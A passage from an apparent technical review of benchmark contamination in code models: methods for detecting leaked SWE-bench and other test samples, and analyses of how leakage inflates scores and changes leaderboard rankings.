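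In SWE-bench Verified, 27% of issue texts give the answer away by mentioning the path of the right file. Liang and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy for only the issues in which simple rules found no file path or import statement. An import statement names the part of a project that a program uses, which can reveal where the code is. The table shows the range of accuracy across the ten models.

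| Tasks | All issues | Issues without a path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 50–70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 50–65% |
| Newer tasks from three SWE-bench projects | 50–68% | 38–59% |
| Early tasks from pandas and PyTorch | 38–53% | 31–46% |

The advantage on SWE-bench remains after this correction, so paths in the issue text cannot explain it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models may remember specific tasks or may know the SWE-bench projects unusually well. Only the first explanation would mean that the samples themselves had leaked.

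The evidence that models remember specific tasks is mixed. If models had seen SWE-bench Verified more often than the rest of SWE-bench, they should do better on it. But on issues without a path or import, four of the ten models did no better on SWE-bench Verified than on other SWE-bench tasks. The comparison with newer tasks is stronger evidence, since every model's accuracy was 7 to 15 percentage points lower on those. But the newer tasks come only from Django, SymPy and scikit-learn, while SWE-bench Verified covers 12 projects, so part of the difference may come from the mix of projects. Some of the newer tasks may also predate the models' training cutoffs, in which case the difference would understate the effect of memory.

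A model can often guess a file path from general knowledge of a project. For example, one task concerns `RidgeClassifierCV`, a class in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and the file to change is `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`. A programmer who regularly uses scikit-learn might guess this path without having seen the bug. The file-path test is therefore good evidence that models know these projects, which helps them find bugs, but it doesn't show that they have seen the fixes.

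Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much this familiarity matters by disguising the projects. They renamed files, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug. Tests confirmed that the code changes had neither fixed the bug nor broken anything else. With all the changes combined, pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points in four models, and renaming had the largest effect.

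The same disguise did not lower pass@1 on tasks created after the models' release, although the models needed more steps. This suggests that the disguise does not simply make every task harder. But the drop on SWE-bench Verified is an average for the whole benchmark, so it does not identify any leaked samples. The models' familiarity with Django's names could cause the drop even if no fix had leaked.

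### Asking a model for the fix

If a model can reproduce details of a gold patch that it could not have worked out from the prompt, that is direct evidence of memorisation. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for this on SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5, which had the correct answer, questioned each model for up to 15 turns and could change its approach after every reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained, and a second check looked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much.

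All three models recalled details of some tasks. Besides GPT-5.2's patch for the Django login function, OpenAI gives an example in which Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and reproduced the corrected pattern for valid Django usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted code from Astropy word for word, including a comment. This example is weaker evidence of a leaked fix, because the gold patch deletes the quoted lines, so Claude could have learned them from a copy of Astropy that predates the fix.

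OpenAI published a few of the strongest examples but not the number of tasks that produced them. The examples show leaks in models from all three developers, but they would look the same whether the models could recall 5 tasks or 300. Estimating a rate would require applying the same standard to every task and reporting all the results. It would also require control tasks that the models could not have seen, to measure how often the questioning produces a false alarm. OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro and describes the cases it found there as much rarer and less serious. No model reproduced a complete gold patch there. The comparison is useful because the method was the same, but OpenAI gave no numbers for it either.

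Chen, Yang and colleagues report how often models showed signs of recalling tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Human experts broke each issue into pieces and revealed them to a model one round at a time, starting with the most general. After each round, they checked whether the reply contained correct details that were not yet in the prompt. Every model evaluated showed some evidence of recall in more than 65% of tasks. In more than 18%, the model recalled part of the patch, specific changed lines or details of the tests.

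The 18% figure is more informative about leaked fixes because the broader figure also counts tasks where a model named the right file or function but not the fix. The file-path test shows that a model can often do that from knowledge of the project. Even the 18% may include some good guesses, particularly for short fixes. The researchers report no control group of newer tasks for this experiment, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

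Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tried to detect whether a model was recalling a fix without asking it to recall one. The method assumes that a model will give the same answer every time if it remembers a fix, but different answers if it has to work one out. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each, in separate sessions. A score combined the similarity between the five patches with their similarity to the gold patch, and Song reports that this score separated leaked from clean tasks perfectly.

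This result is circular, because Song used the score to decide which tasks were leaked. Song reclassified one suspected leak as clean because its score was low, and moved a task chosen for its faulty tests to the leaked group because its score was higher. Under the original labels, the low-scoring suspected leak ranks below two tasks from the other groups. A model can also give identical answers without having memorized them. The issue text for the Django login task, one of the two highest-scoring tasks, includes the two-line fix, so a model could copy the same lines in every session.

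### BenchChecker: searching a project's history

BenchChecker, a tool by Wu and colleagues, checks whether a model trained on a project and whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If both are true, the model has probably been exposed to the fix, because model developers usually collect recent copies of repositories. The tool doesn't use the model's patches as evidence, since a model can work out the gold patch from the issue or write a memorized fix differently. It needs only the model's text output and cutoff date, and the project's public history.

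The first stage tests whether the model trained on the repository. It asks the model to complete pieces of code, called signature snippets, that would be hard to complete without having seen the project. Each snippet consists of a query, q, and a target, t, the single word that should come next. A good snippet meets three conditions:

- It occurs more than once in the repository, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text.
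- Its target is rare in other repositories, so general knowledge of programming is little help.
- Its query gives few clues to the target. Formally, the conditional entropy H(t | q), which measures the remaining uncertainty about t once q is known, must be high.

To find repeated material, BenchChecker looks for copied blocks of code, recurring text such as licence notices, and words that often appear together. In one project, for example, `enableTypeCheck` regularly follows `getOptions`. The query would be the code up to `enableTypeCheck`, and the model would have to supply that word.

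BenchChecker measures rarity in a reference collection of public code. It estimates the uncertainty with a small language model, which is less likely to have memorised the project. Since a long name often repeats parts of words already in the query, BenchChecker ignores those parts and uses the remaining part that is hardest to predict.

The model then generates many responses to each query, and a hit occurs if at least one contains the exact target. Even a model that has never seen the repository will get some hits by chance. If P₀ is the probability of such a hit, the probability of at least k hits from n queries is

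p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n−i), summed over i from k to n.

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so many hits. Wu and colleagues found that P₀ = 0.08 worked best for Python, so a model given 20 queries would get 1.6 hits on average by chance. The probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 hits are 0.189, 0.328, 0.271, 0.141 and 0.052, which add up to 0.982. If the model gets 5 hits, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is p = 1 − 0.982 = 0.018, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Four hits would give p = 0.07, which is above the threshold.

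The result depends heavily on P₀. For Java, whose code is more repetitive, the best value of P₀ was 0.2, so 5 hits from 20 queries would give p = 0.37. For closed models, the researchers estimated P₀ separately for each model, using repositories created after that model's training cutoff.

The formula also assumes that the hits are independent, but snippets from the same project often share structure. BenchChecker removes near-duplicate queries to reduce this problem. It also gives more weight to hits on rare and unpredictable targets, whereas the example counts every hit equally. The p-value is therefore better understood as a score for how strong the evidence is than as an exact probability.

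The second stage, which doesn't query the model, looks for the fix in the cutoff snapshot, the last version of the project before the training cutoff. BenchChecker first removes comments from the gold patch and standardises its formatting, then uses the structure of the code to find the corresponding place in the snapshot. Another model converts both pieces of code into embeddings and compares them. If every part of the patch has a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7, BenchChecker flags the sample as leaked. For the Django login task, it would look for the two added lines in the login function.

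Developers may have rewritten a fix so thoroughly that the similarity is too low to flag the sample. In that case, BenchChecker applies the corresponding code from the snapshot, instead of the patch, to the version with the bug and runs the benchmark's tests. If they all pass, the snapshot contains an equivalent fix and BenchChecker flags the sample. This check serves only as a fallback because it often fails for technical reasons, for example when the newer code uses a variable that did not exist in the old version. Without it, the second stage would have found 89% of the leaked SWE-bench Verified samples instead of 98%.

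### How reliable are BenchChecker's flags?

Wu and colleagues validated the method by comparing its flags with The Stack v2, a public collection of code that ends in September 2023. They used three open models and six benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, BugsInPy and Defects4J. The AUC was around 0.9, far higher than for the four membership tests. With StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, it was 0.945. BenchChecker found 98% of the leaked samples and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. It was less sensitive on Java, where it found about three quarters of the leaked samples in Defects4J.

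Part of the validation is based on an error. The researchers state that all three models were trained on The Stack v2, but two of them, StarCoder and CodeGen2, date from May 2023, before that collection was complete. According to Zhou and colleagues, StarCoder's data came from the original version of The Stack, which ends in 2022. The researchers therefore compared the flags with the right training data only for StarCoder2. The error may have little practical effect, since most of the fixes in these benchmarks are from before 2023 and the second stage does not depend on the model's answers.

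BenchChecker can miss a leak if the fix was in an older copy of the project but had disappeared by the cutoff. Such cases account for 87% of the leaked samples that the second stage missed, and make up about 3% of samples in the Python benchmarks and 10% in the Java ones, where outdated copies of projects are more common. In the other 13% of missed samples, developers had heavily reorganised the fix. In Jackson Databind, a Java library for converting data, they had moved a security check from one class to another, leaving only a short call in the original place. BenchChecker also doesn't search issue discussions, so it misses leaks that occurred only there.

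False alarms are possible too. A developer may have stopped collecting code before the stated cutoff, and a fix made between those dates would be in the snapshot but not in the training data. When a company doesn't publish a cutoff, Wu and colleagues assume it was three months before the model's release.

These limits matter more for closed models, because nobody can check the flags against their training data. The first stage found evidence that every closed model in the study had trained on the SWE-bench Verified projects, so the second stage alone determined which samples were flagged. A flag for GPT-5 therefore means that the model appears to have trained on the project and that the fix was in the project's public code at GPT-5's cutoff.

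BenchChecker flagged 326 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (65%) as leaked for Claude 4 models, 351 (70%) for GPT-5, and 371 (74%) for the older GPT-4o. The newer models have had more time to encounter the same old fixes, but fewer tasks were flagged for them, probably because projects keep changing and fewer of these fixes survive in later snapshots. A newer model may still have seen them in older copies or in a project's history of changes.

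The tasks that BenchChecker does not flag are therefore less certain to be clean than tasks created after the cutoff. Nearly all recent models have cutoffs in 2024 or later, while most SWE-bench Verified fixes are from before 2023. The clean subset for such a model is mostly old tasks whose fixes are no longer in the code. Wu and colleagues use these subsets to recalculate the scores of leading systems.

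### Why 65% and 10.6% can both be right

The search of StarCoder's training data had found leaks in only 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified. The two studies examined different models and used different definitions of a leak:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | StarCoder | Claude 4 models |
| Training data | Public, up to 2022 | Secret, with a later cutoff |
| Where they searched | Files in the training data | The project's code at the training cutoff |
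| What counts as a leak | A similar file that annotators judged equivalent | A surviving fix in a project the model appears to have trained on |
| Tasks flagged | 10.6% | 65% |

The later cutoff probably explains only a small part of the difference. When Wu and colleagues searched The Stack v2 directly, they found 78.9% of the SWE-bench Verified patches, even though its data end less than two years after StarCoder's. The search method probably matters more. Zhou and colleagues compared whole texts, so they could easily miss a short fix inside a long file, whereas BenchChecker looks for the fix in the part of the code where it belongs.

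The 65% is therefore the better estimate of how many fixes a recent model has been exposed to, although it depends on what developers are likely to have collected. It does not estimate how many fixes the model has memorised. Chen, Yang and colleagues also report 65%, but the match is a coincidence, because their figure measures what models could recall about a task, including file names. Their figure for recall of the patch or tests is much lower, at over 18%, as one would expect if models do not memorise every fix they are exposed to.

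## How much does a leaked sample raise a score?

The effect of leaked samples on a benchmark score depends on how many there are and how much better the model does on them. If r is the leakage ratio, then

score = (1 − r) × clean pass rate + r × leaked pass rate.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that 10.6% of the samples in SWE-bench Verified are leaked for StarCoder. Suppose a model with the same leaked share solves 50% of the clean tasks and 70% of the leaked ones. Its score is 0.894 × 50% + 0.106 × 70% = 52.1%, only 2.1 percentage points above its score on the clean tasks. Even if it solved every leaked task, its score would be 55.3%.

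The score differs from the clean pass rate by r × (leaked pass rate − clean pass rate), where r is the share of samples that leaked. If the leaked pass rate is 20 points higher than the clean one, the difference would be 0.4 points at HumanEval's ratio of 1.8%, and 13 points at the 65% that Wu and colleagues estimate for Claude 4 models on SWE-bench Verified. The other estimate for SWE-bench Verified would give about a sixth of that. Every QuixBugs sample leaked to StarCoder, so there is no clean pass rate to compare with.

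The formula holds whatever the reason for the gap between the two pass rates. How much the leak itself raised the score depends on how many of the leaked samples the model would have solved without exposure. If it would have solved 65% of them anyway because they were easier, the leak accounts for only 5 points of the 20-point gap and raises the total score by about 0.5 points.

### Six solved problems in APPS

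Zhou and colleagues divided the 5,000 test problems in APPS into those they had confirmed as leaked and all the others, then compared pass rates on the two groups. They tested three sizes of StarCoder, using a simple instruction and no worked examples.

| Model | Problems | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-7B | Leaked | 4.4% | 8.9% | 13.3% |
| StarCoder-7B | Other | 0.9% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
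| StarCoder-3B | Leaked | 3.7% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| StarCoder-3B | Other | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| StarCoder-1B | Leaked | 3.7% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| StarCoder-1B | Other | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

StarCoder-7B's pass@1 was 4.9 times as high on the leaked problems as on the others. This ratio probably rests on very few solved problems. On the leaked problems, pass@2 is twice pass@1 and pass@3 is three times pass@1. That pattern would result if each model made three attempts per problem and solved a few problems exactly once. By the formula for pass@k, a problem solved once in three attempts adds 1/3 to the total for pass@1, 2/3 for pass@2 and 1 for pass@3. With 45 leaked problems, six of them solved once, the results are

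- pass@1 = (6 × 1/3) / 45 = 4.4%
- pass@2 = (6 × 2/3) / 45 = 8.9%
- pass@3 = 6 / 45 = 13.3%

The figures for the two smaller models fit five solved problems out of 45. They also fit ten out of 90, with twelve out of 90 for StarCoder-7B. If each model made three attempts, no other total up to 108, the number of leaked problems in APPS, fits all three models. A total of 45 is more plausible than 90, because an even split of the 108 between the training and test halves would put 54 in the test half.

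These counts are inferred from rounded percentages, but they give an idea of the uncertainty. Six out of 45 has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 26%, so pass@3 could be 3 to 12 times as high for the leaked problems as the 2.2% for the others. For pass@1, with six successes in 135 attempts, the estimated ratio is 4.9 but could be about 2 to 10. If the count were twelve out of 90 instead, the intervals would be somewhat narrower. The two groups therefore probably differ, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

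The pattern also shows little sign of recall. A model that had memorised a solution would often reproduce it more than once in three attempts, but on this reconstruction no model solved any leaked problem more than once. The ratio is larger for the smaller models (about 9 for StarCoder-3B and 12 for StarCoder-1B) only because they solved so few of the other problems. Each solved one fewer leaked problem than StarCoder-7B.

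The leaked problems may have been easier than the rest, which could explain part or all of the gap. APPS ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems. The leaked problems came largely from repositories of LeetCode solutions, where programmers may be more likely to post answers to popular or easy problems. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have an equivalent in Olmo 3's training data. The APPS comparison does not separate the leaked problems by difficulty, so it cannot show how many of them StarCoder would have solved without the leak.

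The leaked problems hardly affect the overall score. If 45 of the 5,000 problems are leaked, the leaked share r is 0.9%. StarCoder-7B has a pass@1 of 4.4% on the leaked problems and 0.9% on the others, so its overall pass@1 is 0.991 × 0.9% + 0.009 × 4.4% = 0.93%. Removing the leaked problems would lower it by 0.03 percentage points.

### Leaderboard scores without the flagged tasks

Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for much stronger systems, using 123 public leaderboard submissions for SWE-bench Verified and 36 for the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark of the same kind. The submissions ran up to October 2025. For each model, they removed the tasks flagged by BenchChecker, which looks for fixes that were still in a project's public code at the model's training cutoff, and recalculated the resolution rate on the remaining tasks, the clean subset.

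The best SWE-bench Verified system built on GPT-4 resolved 112 of 500 tasks (22.4%), but only 17 of the 132 tasks in its clean subset (12.9%). This is a drop of 9.5 percentage points, or 42.5% in relative terms. The best system overall, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed, resolved 394 of 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 in its clean subset (74.7%), a relative drop of 5.2%.

These drops compare the clean subset with the whole benchmark, which includes the clean tasks. Subtracting the clean counts from the totals gives the rates for the flagged tasks alone. GPT-4 resolved 95 of 368 flagged tasks (25.8%), about twice its clean rate. Doubao-Seed resolved 264 of 326 flagged tasks (81.0%), compared with 74.7% of the clean tasks.

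Wu and colleagues see the smaller relative drops in newer models as a sign that these models generalise better. That may be true, but relative drops make the improvement look steadier than it was. In percentage points, the drop rose from 9.5 for GPT-4 to 13.9 for GPT-4o and 15.6 for DeepSeek-V3, then fell to 4.1 for Doubao-Seed. A very strong system also has less to gain from a leak, because it can solve most of the tasks without one.

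The largest relative drop on Multi-SWE-bench was 55.9%, for a system using Llama-4. It resolved 20 of 128 tasks, but only 4 of the 58 clean ones. One more success would have reduced the drop to 45%, so the exact figure means little. Still, the ten best systems all did worse on the clean tasks, with drops of at least 9.9%.

The drops were generally larger on harder tasks. The ten best systems on SWE-bench Verified had drops of 20% or more on tasks estimated to take a developer one to four hours. On Multi-SWE-bench, the average drop was about 40% for medium tasks and 20% for easy ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory as bugs become harder.

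The ten results on SWE-bench Verified are weaker evidence for this than ten independent results would be. The one-to-four-hour group has only 42 tasks, and the eight top systems that use Claude 4 models or Doubao-Seed each have 25 clean tasks in it, probably the same ones. If the 17 flagged tasks happened to be easier, all eight systems would show a drop even if none had memorized a fix. The group estimated at more than four hours has only three tasks, one of them clean, so a system that resolved one flagged task but not the clean one has a reported drop of 100%.

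Having a fix in the training data often did not help. All ten top systems failed on 30 flagged tasks, in 16 cases because they looked for the bug in the wrong place. In one Django task, the gold patch changes a single line in `_get_timezone_name`, but TRAE with Doubao-Seed changed `_prepare_tzname_delta`, a function in a different file. Clean tasks could also offer help through hints about the solution in the issue text, which appeared in 21 of the 61 clean tasks that all ten systems solved.

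### Adjusting for difficulty

The clean subset is harder than the whole benchmark. For Doubao-Seed, tasks estimated to take one to four hours make up 14.4% of the clean subset but only 8.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Part of the drop in score therefore comes from the harder mix of tasks, not from leakage. The counts published by Wu and colleagues can be used to correct for this by giving each difficulty group the weight it has in the full benchmark.

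| Estimated time for a developer | Share of full benchmark | Clean tasks resolved by Doubao-Seed | Clean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194/500 = 38.8% | 48 of 57 | 84.2% |
| 15–60 minutes | 261/500 = 52.2% | 73 of 91 | 80.2% |
| 1–4 hours | 42/500 = 8.4% | 9 of 25 | 36.0% |
| Over 4 hours | 3/500 = 0.6% | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The adjusted rate is

0.388 × 84.2% + 0.522 × 80.2% + 0.084 × 36.0% + 0.006 × 0% = 77.6%.

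After adjusting for difficulty, Doubao-Seed's score is 1.2 points below the original 78.8%, compared with 4.1 points before the adjustment. Difficulty therefore accounts for about 70% of the drop. With only 174 clean tasks, the remaining 1.2 points can't be distinguished from chance.

GPT-4 passes 12 of the 41 clean samples in the easiest group, 5 of 72 in the next and none in the two hardest. Weighting these pass rates by each group's share of the full benchmark gives an adjusted rate of 0.388 × 29.3% + 0.522 × 6.9% = 15.0%. The unadjusted rate is 12.9%, compared with 22.4% on the full benchmark, so difficulty accounts for only about a fifth of the drop from 22.4% to 12.9%. The same calculation for the best submissions with four other models gives similar corrections.

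| Model | Full benchmark | Clean subset | Clean subset, adjusted for difficulty | Remaining drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 33.3% | 36.0% | 11.2 |
| Claude 3.7 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 56.8% | 6.4 |
| Claude 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 4.1 |
| Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% | 1.2 |

The adjustment adds between 2 and 4 points to every clean score. This matters most for the newest systems, whose drops were already small. GPT-4 and GPT-4o still show a substantial drop. For example, among tasks estimated to take 15 to 60 minutes, GPT-4 resolved 19.0% of the flagged tasks but 6.9% of the clean ones. Doubao-Seed resolved a slightly higher share of the clean tasks in this group (80.2%) than of the flagged ones (77.6%).

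Llama-4 had the largest drop on Multi-SWE-bench, from 15.6% on all the tasks to 6.9% on the clean ones. A difference in difficulty does not explain this drop. Llama-4 resolved 3 of the 15 easy clean tasks, 1 of the 23 medium ones and none of the hard ones. Weighting these rates by the full benchmark's mix of difficulties gives 6.4%, but this estimate depends on only four resolved tasks.

Even the adjusted drops don't isolate the effect of the leaks, because the four groups are broad, and flagged and clean tasks in the same group can differ in other ways. The fixes that BenchChecker flags have often survived for years, and may tend to be in simpler or more stable parts of a project. If so, flagged tasks could be easier for reasons that the time estimates don't capture, and the adjusted drop would still be too large. Errors in the flags would usually make it too small, because leaked tasks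 that went unflagged raise the clean pass rate.

### Planting the leak

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak by deliberately adding test samples to the training data. They train one model with the samples and another without them, then compare the two models' scores on the same questions, so differences in difficulty between leaked and clean samples don't affect the comparison.

Deliberately leaking benchmark questions into fine-tuning data can raise scores considerably. When Wang and colleagues leaked questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks to four reasoning models, the models' average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. In their other experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with half of each benchmark leaked. Before any reinforcement learning, the model averaged 47.2% on the full benchmarks, 8.8 points higher than the 38.4% it averaged after clean fine-tuning.

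The effect depended on the form of the leak. The fine-tuning leak included answers along with the questions. When Wang and colleagues instead leaked only the questions, during reinforcement learning, the model averaged 39.7%, compared with 40.5% for the model trained on clean data in both stages, so this kind of exposure brought no measurable benefit.

A single copy in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, can affect a model without raising its score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each number of copies, the researchers fitted a curve to the models' loss on the reference solutions:

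L(C) = E + C₀ × C^(−α).

C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ and α describe how quickly the loss falls as C grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. For clean training data, they estimated E at 3.594. With one copy of the test set in the training data, almost every model had a loss below this value. If the fitted curve holds far beyond the sizes they tested, one copy made the reference solutions more predictable to these models than any amount of clean training would.

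With up to about 10 leaked copies, the share of correct answers stayed close to that of the clean models, and it rose sharply only at around 100. The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which shows that the models had memorised the solutions and still couldn't solve the problems. Sampling tokens more randomly reduced the scores of heavily contaminated models by up to a factor of 40, and longer solutions were harder to reproduce from memory.

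The threshold of 100 copies does not apply directly to large models. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, and the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies amount to about 2% of the training data for the largest model and 20% for the smallest. HumanEval prompts have a median of 99 copies on GitHub, but these are a tiny share of a modern model's training data. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more fresh data weakened the effect of a leak, while larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Their clean models solved almost none of the problems. A more capable model that can nearly solve a problem might need much less memorization to solve it.

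### Planted leaks in code

Two groups have run experiments of this kind on code. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied translating code between programming languages, writing code from a description, and describing existing code. They replaced some samples in the pretraining data of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with an equal number of test samples. Then they fine-tuned the models on up to 100,000 clean examples of each task.

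After this fine-tuning, the planted samples made no significant difference to the scores. Without it, they raised GPT-2's scores for writing code by 14% to 85% on CrystalBLEU, which measures how closely generated code matches the reference text. These are relative gains, and GPT-2 was very poor at the task, scoring less than 2 out of 100 even after fine-tuning. The result suggests that extensive later training can remove the advantage from a leak, at least in small models, whereas the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues trained kept much of theirs.

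Yang and colleagues could not retrain larger models, so they took samples from the public training data of LLaMA and StarCoder and tested the models on both the originals and versions with renamed functions and variables. When the training data contained a description together with its code, the models scored 5.6% to 21.8% higher on the originals in code generation. For example, StarCoder's CrystalBLEU score for Java was 27.9 on the originals and 25.4 on the altered versions. The new names could themselves have made the task harder, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same kind of change made no significant difference when the training data contained only the code and the researchers had written a new description.

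The advantage was significant only when the model had seen the question and answer together, not when it had seen just one of them or both in separate places. This may matter for SWE-bench, because a project's code can contain a fix without the issue that led to it. However, Yang and colleagues tested the separate condition in large models only for code translation. They also measured similarity to a reference text rather than running tests on the generated code, so their percentages cannot be converted into changes in pass@1 or the resolution rate.

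Spiesberger and colleagues measured whether programs worked. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 210 MBPP problems, half of the set they used, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the training data used exact copies of the problems, and another used reworded equivalents. They tested the model on the original problems from both halves and on HumanEval. The figures for both halves together are averages of the results for each half.

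| Fine-tuning data | Planted half | Other half | Both halves | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Reworded equivalents | 55.1% | 53.6% | 54.4% | 67.0% |

Leaking exact copies of half the samples raised the score on that half by 16.6 points but hardly changed it on the other half, and the total score rose by 9.5 points. Leaking reworded equivalents raised the score on the leaked half by less, but it raised the score on the other half by almost as much as on the leaked half, so the total rose by 8.0 points. The standard errors are about 3.5 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Olmo 3 had also seen equivalents of every MBPP problem before the experiment, so these increases are in addition to any gain from that earlier exposure.

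Comparing leaked samples with clean ones can understate the effect of a leak. In the test with reworded problems, the model scored only 1.5 points higher on the planted half than on the other half, which would suggest that the leak raised the total score by less than 1 point. The total actually rose by 8.0 points, because the supposedly clean half improved too. Some of that rise may be real learning, since the HumanEval score also rose, by 11.7 points. However, training on problems that merely resembled MBPP had little effect, raising the MBPP score to 48.8% and leaving HumanEval at 53.1%.

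None of these experiments added fixes from large projects to a model's training data and then measured its resolution rate, so the effect of a leaked gold patch on SWE-bench remains unmeasured. If training on one Django fix also helps a model with other Django tasks, the clean pass rate on SWE-bench Verified is too high as well. The small drop for Doubao-Seed would then understate how much training on the benchmark's projects raised its score.

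## When does leakage change which system looks better?

Leakage reverses a ranking only if the weaker system gains more from it than the stronger one, and by more than the true gap between them. Suppose system A would score a without leaked samples and system B would score b, with a > b. If leakage adds g_A to one score and g_B to the other, B appears to lead when

g_B − g_A > a − b.

The gains depend on the leaked share r and on how much exposure helps. As a simple model, suppose exposure lets a system solve a share m of the leaked tasks it would otherwise have failed, and that leaked tasks are as hard as the rest. A then gains r × m × (1 − a), and B gains r × m × (1 − b). If r and m are the same for both, the apparent gap is

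(a − b) × (1 − r × m).

This is smaller than the true gap, because the weaker system has more failures to turn into successes, but the order stays the same. Unequal exposure can reverse it, as this example with m = 0.3 shows:

| Leaked share | Score of A | Score of B | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 56.0% | A by 4.0 points |
| 50% for both | 66.0% | 62.6% | A by 3.4 points |
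| 10% for A, 50% for B | 61.2% | 62.6% | B by 1.4 points |

In the last row B gains 6.6 points and A gains 1.2. The difference of 5.4 points exceeds the true gap of 4.

Xiao and Cheng (2026) report both cases in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They compared 47 public models on the original and reworded questions of four general benchmarks, none of which tests programming. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. They then added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one of these fell 17 places when the questions were reworded and another fell 10.

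Rewording questions cannot reveal whether a model learned from equivalent ones, so Xiao and Cheng repeated the comparison with newly written questions. The correlation was still 0.972. But the 47 models range from weak to strong, and a correlation over such a wide range depends mostly on the large gaps between models. It is weak evidence that two models ranked next to each other are in the right order.

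### Scaffolds that share a model

Leakage is least likely to change which system looks better when a paper compares several scaffolds on one model, because the model's exposure to leaked samples is the same in every run. *DebugRepair* (2026), which presents a program repair system, defends its results on Defects4J and QuixBugs by noting that the rival systems used the same model.

It also reports a test on HumanEval-Java, a dataset released after the training cutoff of that model, GPT-3.5. DebugRepair fixed 153 of the 163 bugs, compared with 137 and 130 for two rivals. However, *ConDefects* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset as essentially a conversion of HumanEval, published in 2021, with artificial bugs added, so GPT-3.5 could have seen the correct programs in Python. The systems' shared use of GPT-3.5 is therefore a better reason to trust their ranking than the dataset's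 release date.

A similar problem affects Defects4J-Trans, a version of Defects4J with rewritten code. *CausalRepair* (2026) reports that its own system repaired 289 bugs on it, compared with 200 for the rival ReinFix and 97 for the baseline BaseDeepSeek. The rewritten version came out in October 2024, after the training cutoff of the model, DeepSeek-V3, but the bugs are much older, so the model may still know their fixes even though the surrounding code looks different.

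The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard is also consistent with shared exposure. Seven of the ten best submissions that Wu and colleagues examined with BenchChecker used Claude 4 models. On the clean subset, their scores fell by 5.4 to 8.3 percentage points, and their order stayed the same except for one new tie. However, similar drops do not prove equal gains from leakage, because the clean subset's harder mix of tasks would also lower the scores of similar systems by similar amounts.

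Systems that use the same model can still benefit unequally from leakage. *SWE-rebench* (2025) notes that developers often tune their scaffolds on subsets of SWE-bench. A scaffold whose instructions happen to suit those tasks has an advantage that searching the model's training data would not reveal. A scaffold that is better at finding the right file may also let the model use a memorised fix that it would otherwise apply in the wrong place.

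A ranking of scaffolds may also hold for only one model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Two scaffolds, Agentless and EPAM's, ranked in opposite orders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The submissions do not show why. Leakage is one possible cause, but teams also improve and retune their scaffolds between submissions.

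### Models of different generations

Leakage can, however, change which of two models looks better. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) argues that relative differences between models remain informative despite some leakage. By the condition above, this is true only if leakage raises the models' scores by similar amounts or the gaps between the models are large.

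De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, provide a way to check whether leakage changes which system looks better. They rewrote the faulty functions in Defects4J without changing what the functions do, for example by renaming variables or turning `for` loops into `while` loops. They gave seven models the original and rewritten versions ten times each. On the rewritten versions, the average success rate fell by 4.0 points for GPT-4o and 16.0 points for Llama 3.1.

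These averages are hard to compare because each covers only the bugs that that model had fixed at least once in their original form. Multiplying each model's success rate by the number of such bugs gives the expected number of fixes per attempt at the benchmark, which puts the models on a common scale.

| Model | Expected fixes, original code | Expected fixes, rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 316 | 296 |
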